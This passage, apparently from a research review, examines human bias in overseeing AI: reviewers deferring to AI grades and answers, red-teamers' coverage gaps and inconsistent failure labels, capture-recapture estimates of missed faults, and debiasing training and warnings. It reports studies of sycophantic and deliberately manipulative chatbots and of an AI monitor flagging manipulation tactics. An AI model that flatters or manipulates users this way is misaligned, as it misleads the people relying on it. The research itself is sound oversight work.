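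For grades that were too lenient, the label had no clear effect, but the estimate's interval was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis did find that the effect depended on whether the grade was harsh or lenient.

The AI label had the clearest effect on harsh grading among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers, and those who considered themselves good with technology. The estimated effect in these groups was 0.44 to 0.53 points. These estimates compare each group's response to an AI with its response to a colleague, so they don't show which group corrected AI grades least. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it reports that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues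 also advise caution about the differences between groups because some of the intervals overlap.

Their explanation is that harshness made the AI seem competent. But they asked teachers about the grader's ability only after the teachers had chosen a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. The teachers also rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even when the grade was harsh, which makes it harder to see why they would defer to it more.

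Overall, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade their students' work, and they doubted that it was ethically acceptable. Evidently, being sceptical about AI in general doesn't guarantee close scrutiny of a particular grade. The researchers did not ask the teachers whether the label had influenced them, so the experiment shows a bias but not whether the teachers noticed it.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

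A reviewer who can't tell whether an answer is right can say so and pass it to someone better qualified. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit they don't know when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

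In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups could ask for the AI's answer. In the last experiment, it appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
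| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The AI's answers left people more confident and less accurate. In experiment 2, the only one to measure confidence, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when there were no payments, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when there were. Across the experiments that recorded accuracy, participants without payments got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI must therefore have led some people to get questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Payments made people with AI somewhat more accurate, but these people still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

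Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Many would have found chatbots reliable on other questions about films, and a confidence of about 75 would have been reasonable if the AI had been as accurate as the one in Recchia's experiments. The study shows how much damage misplaced trust can do, but not that the trust was unreasonable. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether people's rate of declining would fall as much if the AI were usually right.

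### When deference is reasonable

If an AI is right more often than the reviewer would be, accepting its answers can be the most accurate policy. Let $a$ be the share of answers the AI gets right, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Accuracy after review is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c.$$

This is higher than $a$ only if

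$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If an AI is right 75% of the time, a reviewer improves the results only if the share of wrong answers they correct is more than three times the share of right ones they spoil. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it must be more than 19 times. A reviewer whose skills stay the same can therefore go from improving the results to making them worse as the AI gets better.

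The preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how this can happen. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered it correctly. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they answered incorrectly on about 18% of the questions the model had got right. The ratio between these two rates was only about two to one, which is why the participants did worse than the model.

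A reviewer who reduces accuracy can still be worth having if some mistakes do more harm than others. Out of 100 answers from an AI that is right 75% of the time, a reviewer with the same rates would stop about 9 of the 25 wrong ones and reject about 13 of the 75 right ones. Suppose each rejected answer simply goes to a specialist. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, the review is then worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is probably true for drug doses.

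If a reviewer always defers to the AI, the final accuracy is the same as the AI's own. The reviewer's approval carries no information, because wrong answers are approved as readily as right ones. A hospital that treats this approval as a second opinion may take more risks, even though it still has only the AI's opinion. For this reason, Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing oversight methods with simply accepting the AI's answer. If a method gets 75% of answers right and the AI does equally well without it, the method has not improved accuracy.

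Deferring to the AI also makes sense only if its record is relevant to the question. Answering thousands of tax questions correctly doesn't show that a model would tell the truth about its own goals. Recchia and colleagues worry that people judging a model's claim about its goals might be inclined to believe it because the model is so competent at other things. Recording a judgement before seeing the answer might not remove this bias, because someone who can guess what the model will claim may already have it.

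Experts sometimes rely on AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If both rest on the same shadow in an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to the radiologist or the AI alone.

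### Overriding the AI to suit one's own preferences

Reviewers may also reject an AI's recommendation because it conflicts with their own prejudices. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

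About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told these two groups which kind of AI they had. Before choosing, all had stated which sorts of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them.

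The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, although its advantage may be overstated because the researchers had trained it on the same pool of applicants. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, emphasises the comparison between the two AIs, but it could give the impression that the professionals followed both closely.

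The recommendations still had some influence. Professionals working alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared, but the researchers found no similar reduction in bias by nationality. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Human review therefore failed to block the AI's discrimination, even though the researchers had warned the professionals about it.

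The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. For example, those who said they preferred men were more likely to choose men, whichever AI they had. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. But these preferences influenced choices about as much without an AI as with one.

The professionals may have been aware of these biases. They had stated their preferences and seen them set out in a table before making any choices, which may have encouraged them to choose consistently. A reviewer who knowingly prefers German applicants may need a rule against discriminating and someone to check which recommendations they override, but doesn't need better self-knowledge to stop.

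## Red-teamers: choosing what to test and deciding what counts as a failure

Unlike reviewers, who are given answers to check, red-teamers first have to decide what to ask. They also decide which answers count as failures, and bias can affect both decisions without their noticing. Suppose a tax lawyer is red-teaming an AI tax adviser. The lawyer spends a day asking about business expenses, a familiar subject, and never asks about pensions or tries a question in Spanish. When the adviser recommends an aggressive deduction, the lawyer has to decide whether that is a failure or just bold advice.

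A colleague can check the lawyer's labels by reading the same transcripts, but those transcripts won't show how the adviser handles pensions, because the lawyer never asked about them. The list of failures would be the same whether the adviser handled pension questions well or badly.

### Harms that nobody tries

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models from 324 American crowdworkers. They suggested a few topics but mostly let the workers choose what to try. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code, even though the models were trained partly on Python code. Anthropic staff had also informally found a successful type of attack that was missing from the published data. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects the ideas of a small group.

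These gaps are well documented, but there is little evidence about what caused them. The workers may not have thought of code, or may have lacked the skill to ask for it. Most also earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which gave them an incentive to repeat whatever was quick.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gave red-teamers less choice over what to test. Each of the 225 participants received randomly generated instructions for each conversation, including which safety rule to make the model break and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group to target. The resulting 8,360 conversations covered the chosen groups fairly evenly, except for three that the researchers had trouble recruiting from.

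Random assignment can only cover areas that the organisers have thought of. Weidinger and colleagues compared samples from STAR, Anthropic's project and an exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference with real conversations that users had flagged as unsatisfactory, sorting them all into 20 clusters by content. Two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and images, held 44% of the flagged conversations (1,380 of 3,165) but under 1% of the red-teaming ones (100 of 11,626). This suggests that red-teamers rarely tried the kinds of conversation that users complained about most. It doesn't mean that they missed 44% of harms, because users may flag answers that are merely unhelpful, and STAR's red-teamers could not upload files.

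Red-teamers' backgrounds may be part of the reason. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most employees who do this work have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics. People without that knowledge may overlook how a model marginalises some dialects. The usual framing of red teaming often sidelines this kind of harm, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026).

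There is little direct evidence that recruiting people with relevant experience improves coverage. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korea's less prestigious regional universities to look for stereotypes about people like themselves. Participants drew on discrimination they had experienced to decide what to try. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that participants found anything outsiders would have missed. In STAR, members of a group conducted half of the attacks targeting their group and outsiders conducted the other half. Their success rates did not differ detectably, but they could have found different faults.

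Instructions also shape what red-teamers look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Their instructions ranged from an open invitation to make the AI misbehave to a detailed list of harms in one area. The researchers also gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harm and 14.4% when they did not. The researchers had not added the examples at random, so other differences between the instructions could explain the gap, and human red-teamers may respond differently. Still, their warning that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed" also applies to exercises with human red-teamers.

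The organisers of an exercise can therefore assign areas in advance and record how much of each the team actually covered. In this invented log for the tax adviser, every area has the same number of failures:

| Area | Attempts planned | Attempts made | Failures found | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Business expenses | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Pensions | 200 | 12 | 0 | 22% |
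| Questions in Spanish | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last column gives $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, the failure rate at which a team making $n$ attempts would still have a 5% chance of finding no failures. This formula assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what users will ask. If a team reported only "no failures found", readers couldn't tell whether this rate was 1.5% or 100%.

Red-teamers may miss rare failures even in an area they have covered well. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much 520 harmless responses should change someone's mind about a model's failure rate. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, those responses cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, they cut the odds by a factor of only about 1.3.

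### Deciding what counts as a failure

Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" for their crowdworkers. After each conversation, workers rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the model say something bad. Three other people later rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale. Agreement among all four raters was low, with a kappa of 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the worker's own rating.

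That last increase suggests that red-teamers judged their own attacks somewhat differently than other people did, but kappa can't show whether they were more generous. The red-teamers also knew what they had been trying to achieve, which a reader of the transcript might miss. And some judgements required knowledge the raters may have lacked, such as whether a model's instructions for making a dangerous chemical would work.

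Researchers still often don't state what they count as a failure. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Many of the others borrowed a definition or left the decision to an automated evaluator.

Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two models, and one of the researchers labelled the responses by hand. All eight evaluators classified 89% of the responses the same way. But 39 of the 48 responses that the researcher labelled as successful attacks were among the remaining 11%. The two models' failure rates were 4.4% and 1.9% according to one evaluator, but 3.5% and 7.7% according to another, which reversed their order. The researcher's labels gave nearly equal rates of 4.2% and 5.0%.

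Some of these differences were plain errors, but others came from different ideas of failure. If someone asks a model for fake news and it writes an obvious joke, it has complied with the request but produced nothing likely to deceive. Human red-teamers also have to decide whether such a response counts as a failure. Without a written criterion, their decisions may differ from one person to another, or from one day to the next.

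Wording can affect people's judgements of harm as well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared harm ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and found differences of up to 100 points for the same dangerous content. This is evidence of bias if the raters were supposed to judge the danger. It doesn't show whether they noticed the effect of the wording.

STAR tried to improve the labels by choosing annotators with relevant knowledge. Medical professionals judged conversations about medicine, and members of the targeted group usually judged those about hate speech and stereotypes. Outsiders also judged some of the hate speech and stereotype conversations for comparison. Group members said that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper puts the outsiders' figure at 30% in its text and 39% in a table. The larger number is more plausible,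 because the same table gives 41% for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes. The difference between the two groups of annotators was statistically clear only for hate speech.

Group members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly flattering stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model let a user's offensive remark pass. Neither set of raters was necessarily biased. If a developer wants to know what harms a group, it has good reason to give members' judgements more weight, but it should still say which of these behaviours the rule forbids.

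Two annotators rated each STAR conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate rating, and the researchers kept all three. This arbitration exposed ambiguities in the rules, such as whether a story containing a stereotype promotes it. The researchers were impressed by the arbitrators' reasoning but did not test whether arbitration made the labels more accurate. Arbitration can't correct a shared bias that leads both annotators to similar ratings, because no arbitrator would see the case.

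### When the red-teamer has something to gain

Red-teamers who earn money or prestige from finding failures have a reason to count doubtful ones. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a challenge in which participants looked for cultural stereotypes in four models (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*). According to the trade publication Campaign Asia, online participants submitted 3,104 supposed failures, and 1,887 (61%) were confirmed. Some of the rest may have been duplicates or incomplete reports rather than doubtful failures.

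Another competition shows that red-teamers and developers can disagree about what counts as a fault. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a DEF CON event at which 495 hackers submitted 200 reports about OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The judges, some of whom represented the developer, sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because a report gave an example of a known weakness without showing a systematic flaw. A rejected report could therefore still contain a genuine example. In several cases, however, spot checks showed that the data did not support the hacker's argument.

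The organisers logged every prompt and response, so hackers could not hide the attempts that failed. The prizes also influenced what people tried. When the judges began paying $50 for interesting single examples, they received so many of one common type that they stopped paying for that type after the first day.

The developer's representatives had a stake too, since accepting a report meant admitting that the model's documentation was wrong. In-house red teams may similarly expect their employer's model to pass, and so stop searching early or excuse a borderline response. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats the criticism that such teams know too much about the model, rely on the developer's categories of harm and lack diversity. The paper proposes exercises open to the public, but does not measure whether in-house teams are more lenient or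 miss more failures.

The case against in-house teams rests partly on inference from other research on confirmation bias, such as experiments in which people grew more confident in an AI's wrong answers after researching them. A direct test would give employees the same transcripts and tell a random half of the employees that the model was their company's and the other half that it was a competitor's. If the first group reported fewer failures, the difference would measure their leniency toward their own company's model.

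Such leniency would also distort comparisons between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example of a judge who scores two equally vulnerable systems at failure rates of 46% and 60% because the judge makes different errors on each. If someone other than the finder labeled each outcome, without knowing whose model it was, that would remove the most obvious source of this distortion.

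### Estimating the faults that nobody found

If two teams search the same areas without sharing their results, the overlap between their finds can suggest how many faults remain. Suppose team A finds 40 faults and team B finds 30, of which 12 are the same. Team A found 12 of team B's 30 faults, or 40%. If A also found 40% of all the faults, its 40 finds imply a total of 100. In general, if the teams find $n_A$ and $n_B$ faults with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

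$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A n_B}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100.$$

Together the teams found 58 different faults ($40 + 30 - 12$), so about 42 would remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough, and a standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total from 100 to 97, with a 95% interval of about 65 to 129.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals they can't all catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, describes how software engineers adopted it to estimate the defects left after an inspection. An early study covered 13 inspections, but nobody knew the true number of defects in any of them, so the study could not show whether the estimates were right.

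The calculation assumes that team A is no more likely to find a fault because team B found it. Red teams with similar training will probably violate this assumption, because the same faults will be easy for both. Suppose there are really 200 faults, of which 80 are easy and 120 are hard:

| Faults | Total | Found by A | Found by B | Expected overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 80 | 36 | 27 | about 12 |
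| Hard | 120 | 4 | 3 | about 0 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 30 | about 12 |

The teams search independently within each row, yet their results match the first example and again give an estimate of about 100, half the true number. If neither team could find any of the hard faults, there could be thousands more without changing the estimate. The two lists of finds would look the same whether there were 100 faults or 200, so the teams can't detect the error from them. Teams with different backgrounds make the assumption more plausible, but they can still share a blind spot.

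Other mistakes push the estimate up. If 10 of team A's 40 finds were not real faults, and team B reported none of them, the correct calculation would be $30 \times 30 / 12$, or 75. So an independent person should first confirm the finds and decide which ones are the same fault. Assigning the teams different areas would also make the overlap misleadingly small, so organisers should give both teams the same areas and let them search separately.

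The comparison can also test whether red-teamers recognise the limits of their own search. Before showing team A the faults that team B found, the organisers could ask A what share of them it expects to have found too. If A says 80% but found only 40%, it has overestimated its coverage, at least of the faults that B could find.

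## Training, warnings and feedback for overseers

A red team that finds it has overestimated its coverage won't necessarily search better next time. Someone who learns about a bias still has to recognise it at the right moment and do something about it, and remedies differ in how much help they give with this. For a rater who favours long answers, the main options would look like this:

| Remedy | What the rater would get |
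|---|---|
| Lesson | An explanation that long answers often look more accurate than they are |
| Considering the opposite | An instruction to look for reasons why the shorter answer might be better |
| Practice with feedback | Exercises with known answers and an explanation after each mistake |
| Warning during the task | A message on the rating page when one answer is much longer |
| Own record | A count of how often the rater picked the longer of two matched answers |

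### Telling people about a bias

To correct for a bias, people have to know its direction and rough size. A rater who knows only that length can be misleading may correct too little, or may start rejecting long answers even when they are better.

A lesson can change what people believe about themselves. In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, reading about the limits of introspection removed students' blind spot. The reading described experiments in which people did things for reasons they were unaware of, according to *The Introspection Illusion*, a set of study notes on Knowt. But a rater could accept being as prone to length bias as everyone else and still keep choosing long answers.

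Considering the opposite gives people something specific to do. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting findings about whether it deters murder. People normally find the study that supports their own side more convincing. Asking participants to be fair and unbiased did not help, but the bias largely disappeared when they were asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

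A tax lawyer reviewing an AI's claim that a home office is deductible could similarly assume that it isn't and look for the rule that forbids the deduction. A layperson may not know enough to make that opposing argument. Supplying the argument may not be enough, since seeing a model's arguments for both answers did not reliably improve accuracy in the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

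### Games, videos and practice

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that are the best-known evidence for training. The American intelligence agencies' research arm funded them because it wanted to reduce analysts' biases. Participants took a test of three biases, then either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. They took another version of the test immediately afterwards and a third version online two or three months later.

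The video defined each bias, showed actors committing it, and suggested ways to avoid it, such as considering other explanations. In the first experiment's game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made judgements that could reveal their biases. After each level, they learned how biased they had been and received more practice problems with feedback.

The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better). The second covered anchoring on the first number one sees, assuming that others share one's views, and judging how likely something is by how typical it looks (representativeness). The effect sizes below compare the average reduction in bias with the variation between people. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

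| Bias | Game, at once | Game, months later | Video, at once | Video, months later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

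Across the three biases in each experiment, game players' bias scores fell immediately by 46% in the first experiment and 32% in the second. Months later, they were still 35% and 24% below their starting level. The video reduced scores by 19% and 26% immediately, and by 20% and 19% at the later test. About a fifth of the participants in each experiment did not take the later test.

The game covered only three of the six forms of confirmation bias in the test, but players also improved on the other three, with an effect size of 0.79 immediately afterward and 0.65 after two months. This is encouraging for overseers, who will encounter forms of bias that no course has covered.

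The experiments also tested how well people could recognise and name the biases. In the first, the video raised scores on this test from 35 to 69 out of 100, while the game raised them only from 36 to 59. The video therefore taught people more about bias, even though the game did more to reduce their own. Morewedge and colleagues think the game reduced bias more because it gave people feedback and practice. The game was also about twice as long as the video, and taught some rules of logic and statistics that the video left out.

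The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no untrained group for comparison, so some people may have improved simply because they had taken a similar test before. The training also taught people about the blind spot, which weakens the blind spot result. Someone who remembered the lesson could give more modest answers without being any better at noticing their own biases.

Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, used the second game and video with 277 people and added two groups. One watched another participant's entire game on a mirrored screen, and the other received no training, only a five-minute break between the two tests. The remaining participants played the game or watched the video. Watching someone else play reduced all three biases more than practice on the tests did. The researchers concluded that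 watching another person can be as effective as receiving information about the biases.

A developer could apply this by having new raters watch an experienced rater work through difficult pairs, including the mistakes and corrections. This might work particularly well for people with a blind spot, since they see other people's biases more easily than their own, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

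Yoon and colleagues also taught people, in a few minutes, to average their own estimates with someone else's advice. People took more advice after this training, and more still when it combined information with observation. The combined training improved accuracy further only when an algorithm had optimised the advice. For reviewers of AI outputs, the most readily available advice is often the AI's own answer, so training that makes them more open to advice will help only if the AI is right often enough.

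### Who benefits least

Scopelliti and colleagues tested whether people who think themselves unusually free of bias gain less from training. They gave 297 people their blind spot scale. Half then read an article explaining the fundamental attribution error and how to correct it, and the others read one describing a study of trust. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to reveal the error.

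The training clearly reduced the error among people with blind spot scores below 2.55, but not among those with higher scores. The average score in a larger sample was 1.48, so most people probably benefited. Scopelliti and colleagues suggested that people with large blind spots see little need to correct themselves.

Their statistical model also allows a less damning explanation. Among people who had no training, those with larger blind spots committed the error less often, while blind spot size made almost no difference among those who had the training. People with large blind spots may therefore have gained least from training because they made the error less often to begin with. The result gives developers little reason to exclude such people from rating or to assume that training won't help them.

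### Whether training carries over to real work

People often fail to use what they have learned when a problem looks unfamiliar. Morewedge and colleagues cite several examples from earlier research. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like untrained patients, change their minds about a treatment when its results appear as death rates instead of survival rates. Philosophers trained in logic judge similar moral dilemmas as inconsistently as other academics do. But longer training can work better, and courses in statistics seem to improve people's reasoning about everyday problems.

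A test given straight after training also reminds people to watch for bias, which ordinary work does not. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore hid the test. They gave 290 graduate students in three professional programmes one training session that had reduced confirmation bias in the laboratory. The students also solved a business case in one of their courses, without being told that it tested for bias. Depending on their timetable, some solved it before the training and others after.

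In the case described in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, each student led a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Racing was the worse choice, but people would favour it if they looked mainly for evidence to support it.

Trained students were 19% less likely to choose to race, according to the journal's abstract. *Debiasing Your Decisions*, a news item from the Association for Psychological Science, puts the figure at 29% and reports that the effect was as strong 43 days or more after training as after about 11 days. Trained students also wrote fewer statements in favour of racing and were less confident in their decisions.

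This is the best evidence here that training can work when nobody is reminding people about bias. But the timetable decided who trained first, so the order wasn't random, and the test was a single case in which the cautious choice was right. Training that made students more cautious about everything would have produced the same result. A reviewer who became more cautious about everything would reject more of an AI's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. A developer would need a second case, in which going ahead was the right decision, to tell better judgement from general caution.

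### Warnings during the task

A warning can appear when the bias matters, so people don't have to remember a lesson. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees with its users. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable.

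Some participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. One said only that the chatbot was AI, another warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third gave the same warning and added that this could harm their relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how far they had been in the right in the conflict and whether they intended to do anything to repair it, such as apologise.

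The basic label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they did not detectably weaken people's belief that they had been right or make them more willing to make amends. People who saw these labels also felt just as understood and cared for, and those feelings may be how the flattery worked.

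The title slightly overstates the results. The stronger labels reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than their effect on objectivity. The true reductions could have been as large as about 0.2, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect that would matter. The evidence on making amends is firmer, at least for the strongest label, where any improvement was probably below 0.1. The labels also changed people's opinions of the chatbot only slightly, so a warning that people took more seriously might have a larger effect.

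Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may fail because people think it applies to others. They also cite Puppart and Aru, who found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

More specific information may help reviewers more. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) examined people who saw an algorithm's verdict before deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. The verdict shifted their threshold for declaring a match by 0.45 units when they knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy. The shift was 0.25 among reviewers told that the algorithm was 95% accurate and 0.16 among those told it was 65% accurate. The 0.45 figure comes from a separate experiment, so other differences between the experiments could explain the drop.

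### A prompt at the right moment

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about particular statements. In the study, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points, the chatbot tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or by praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A separate AI system, presented as a cartoon dog, monitored the conversation for such tactics.

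There were five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two read a briefing about the tactics in advance, and one of those then had to write an example as well. In the other two groups, the dog barked when it detected a tactic, named the tactic, and asked a question about what the chatbot had just said. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a reply.

| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer | Flagged manipulative messages |
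|---|---:|---:|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Prompt that could be dismissed | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Prompt that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable prompt clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot, by 18 percentage points. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw this prompt. But people who saw the prompt were not detectably more likely to flag manipulative messages, and did not report seeing more manipulation when asked afterwards.

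Because the groups were small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 8 to 28 points. The results don't show that the dismissable prompt was better than the briefings or the compulsory reply, because the differences could easily be due to chance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the compulsory reply to work best. Forcing people to think harder has reduced reliance on AI in some earlier experiments, but their paper cites one on psychiatric risk assessments in which three such methods failed.

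It's also doubtful whether these people were unaware. The dog had just told them which tactic it suspected, so they may have seen no point in flagging the message themselves. The prompt may also have made them suspicious of all the chatbot's suggestions, which the main measure could not show because it covered only decisions in which the chatbot was steering people. About a third of the dog's alerts in this group were on messages that the researchers had not scripted as manipulative.

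These participants had two conversations, whereas a rater might see such prompts hundreds of times a day. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, although varying its appearance slows this decline.

### When noticing an influence doesn't stop it

Some people notice an influence and follow it anyway. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people with some investing experience to rank the shares of three unnamed drug companies. The participants then discussed their choice with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance, and ranked the shares again. The AI used the same evidence with everyone, but for half of them it tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values.

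Tailoring raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and moved rankings closer to the AI's. It also led people to rate the AI's advice as much more tailored to them (5.57 against 3.39 on a seven-point scale) and to say that the AI had influenced them more (5.20 against 4.46). But they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, more intelligent or more likely to be right.

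Many participants, then, noticed the influence. It wasn't necessarily harmful, since the researchers had chosen shares that people could reasonably rank in any order, and an argument about someone's own circumstances may be a good reason to change their mind. But participants reported the influence only after ranking the shares again, so they may have realised it by seeing that their rankings had changed, when it was too late to resist. Tailoring made a difference only to the rankings. Participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company moved towards the AI's view by about the same amount with or without it.

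Advertising and misinformation provide similar examples. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a shopping experiment in which labelling products as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce an AI's success in promoting them. In another, people who correctly identified that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five studies with 7,286 people, in which training about emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it, but better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. The broader evidence is more favourable. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that advance training about misinformation tactics improved people's ability to tell good information from bad.

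People can also correct a bias without recognising it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024) had 130 people oversee a hiring system that gave biased scores to applicants. Of these, 76 did not notice the bias, but they still changed some of the system's scores, as though it had made ordinary mistakes. Those who did notice seem to have corrected more of the bias, so awareness may have helped. But they also tended to have more positive attitudes towards the applicants, which could explain both why they noticed the bias and why they corrected more of it.

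Raters' awareness of a bias is therefore a poor measure of whether a remedy has worked. A developer might warn raters about length, learn from a survey that they now distrust long answers, and wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. Another might abandon a useful prompt because raters said they hadn't noticed any bias.

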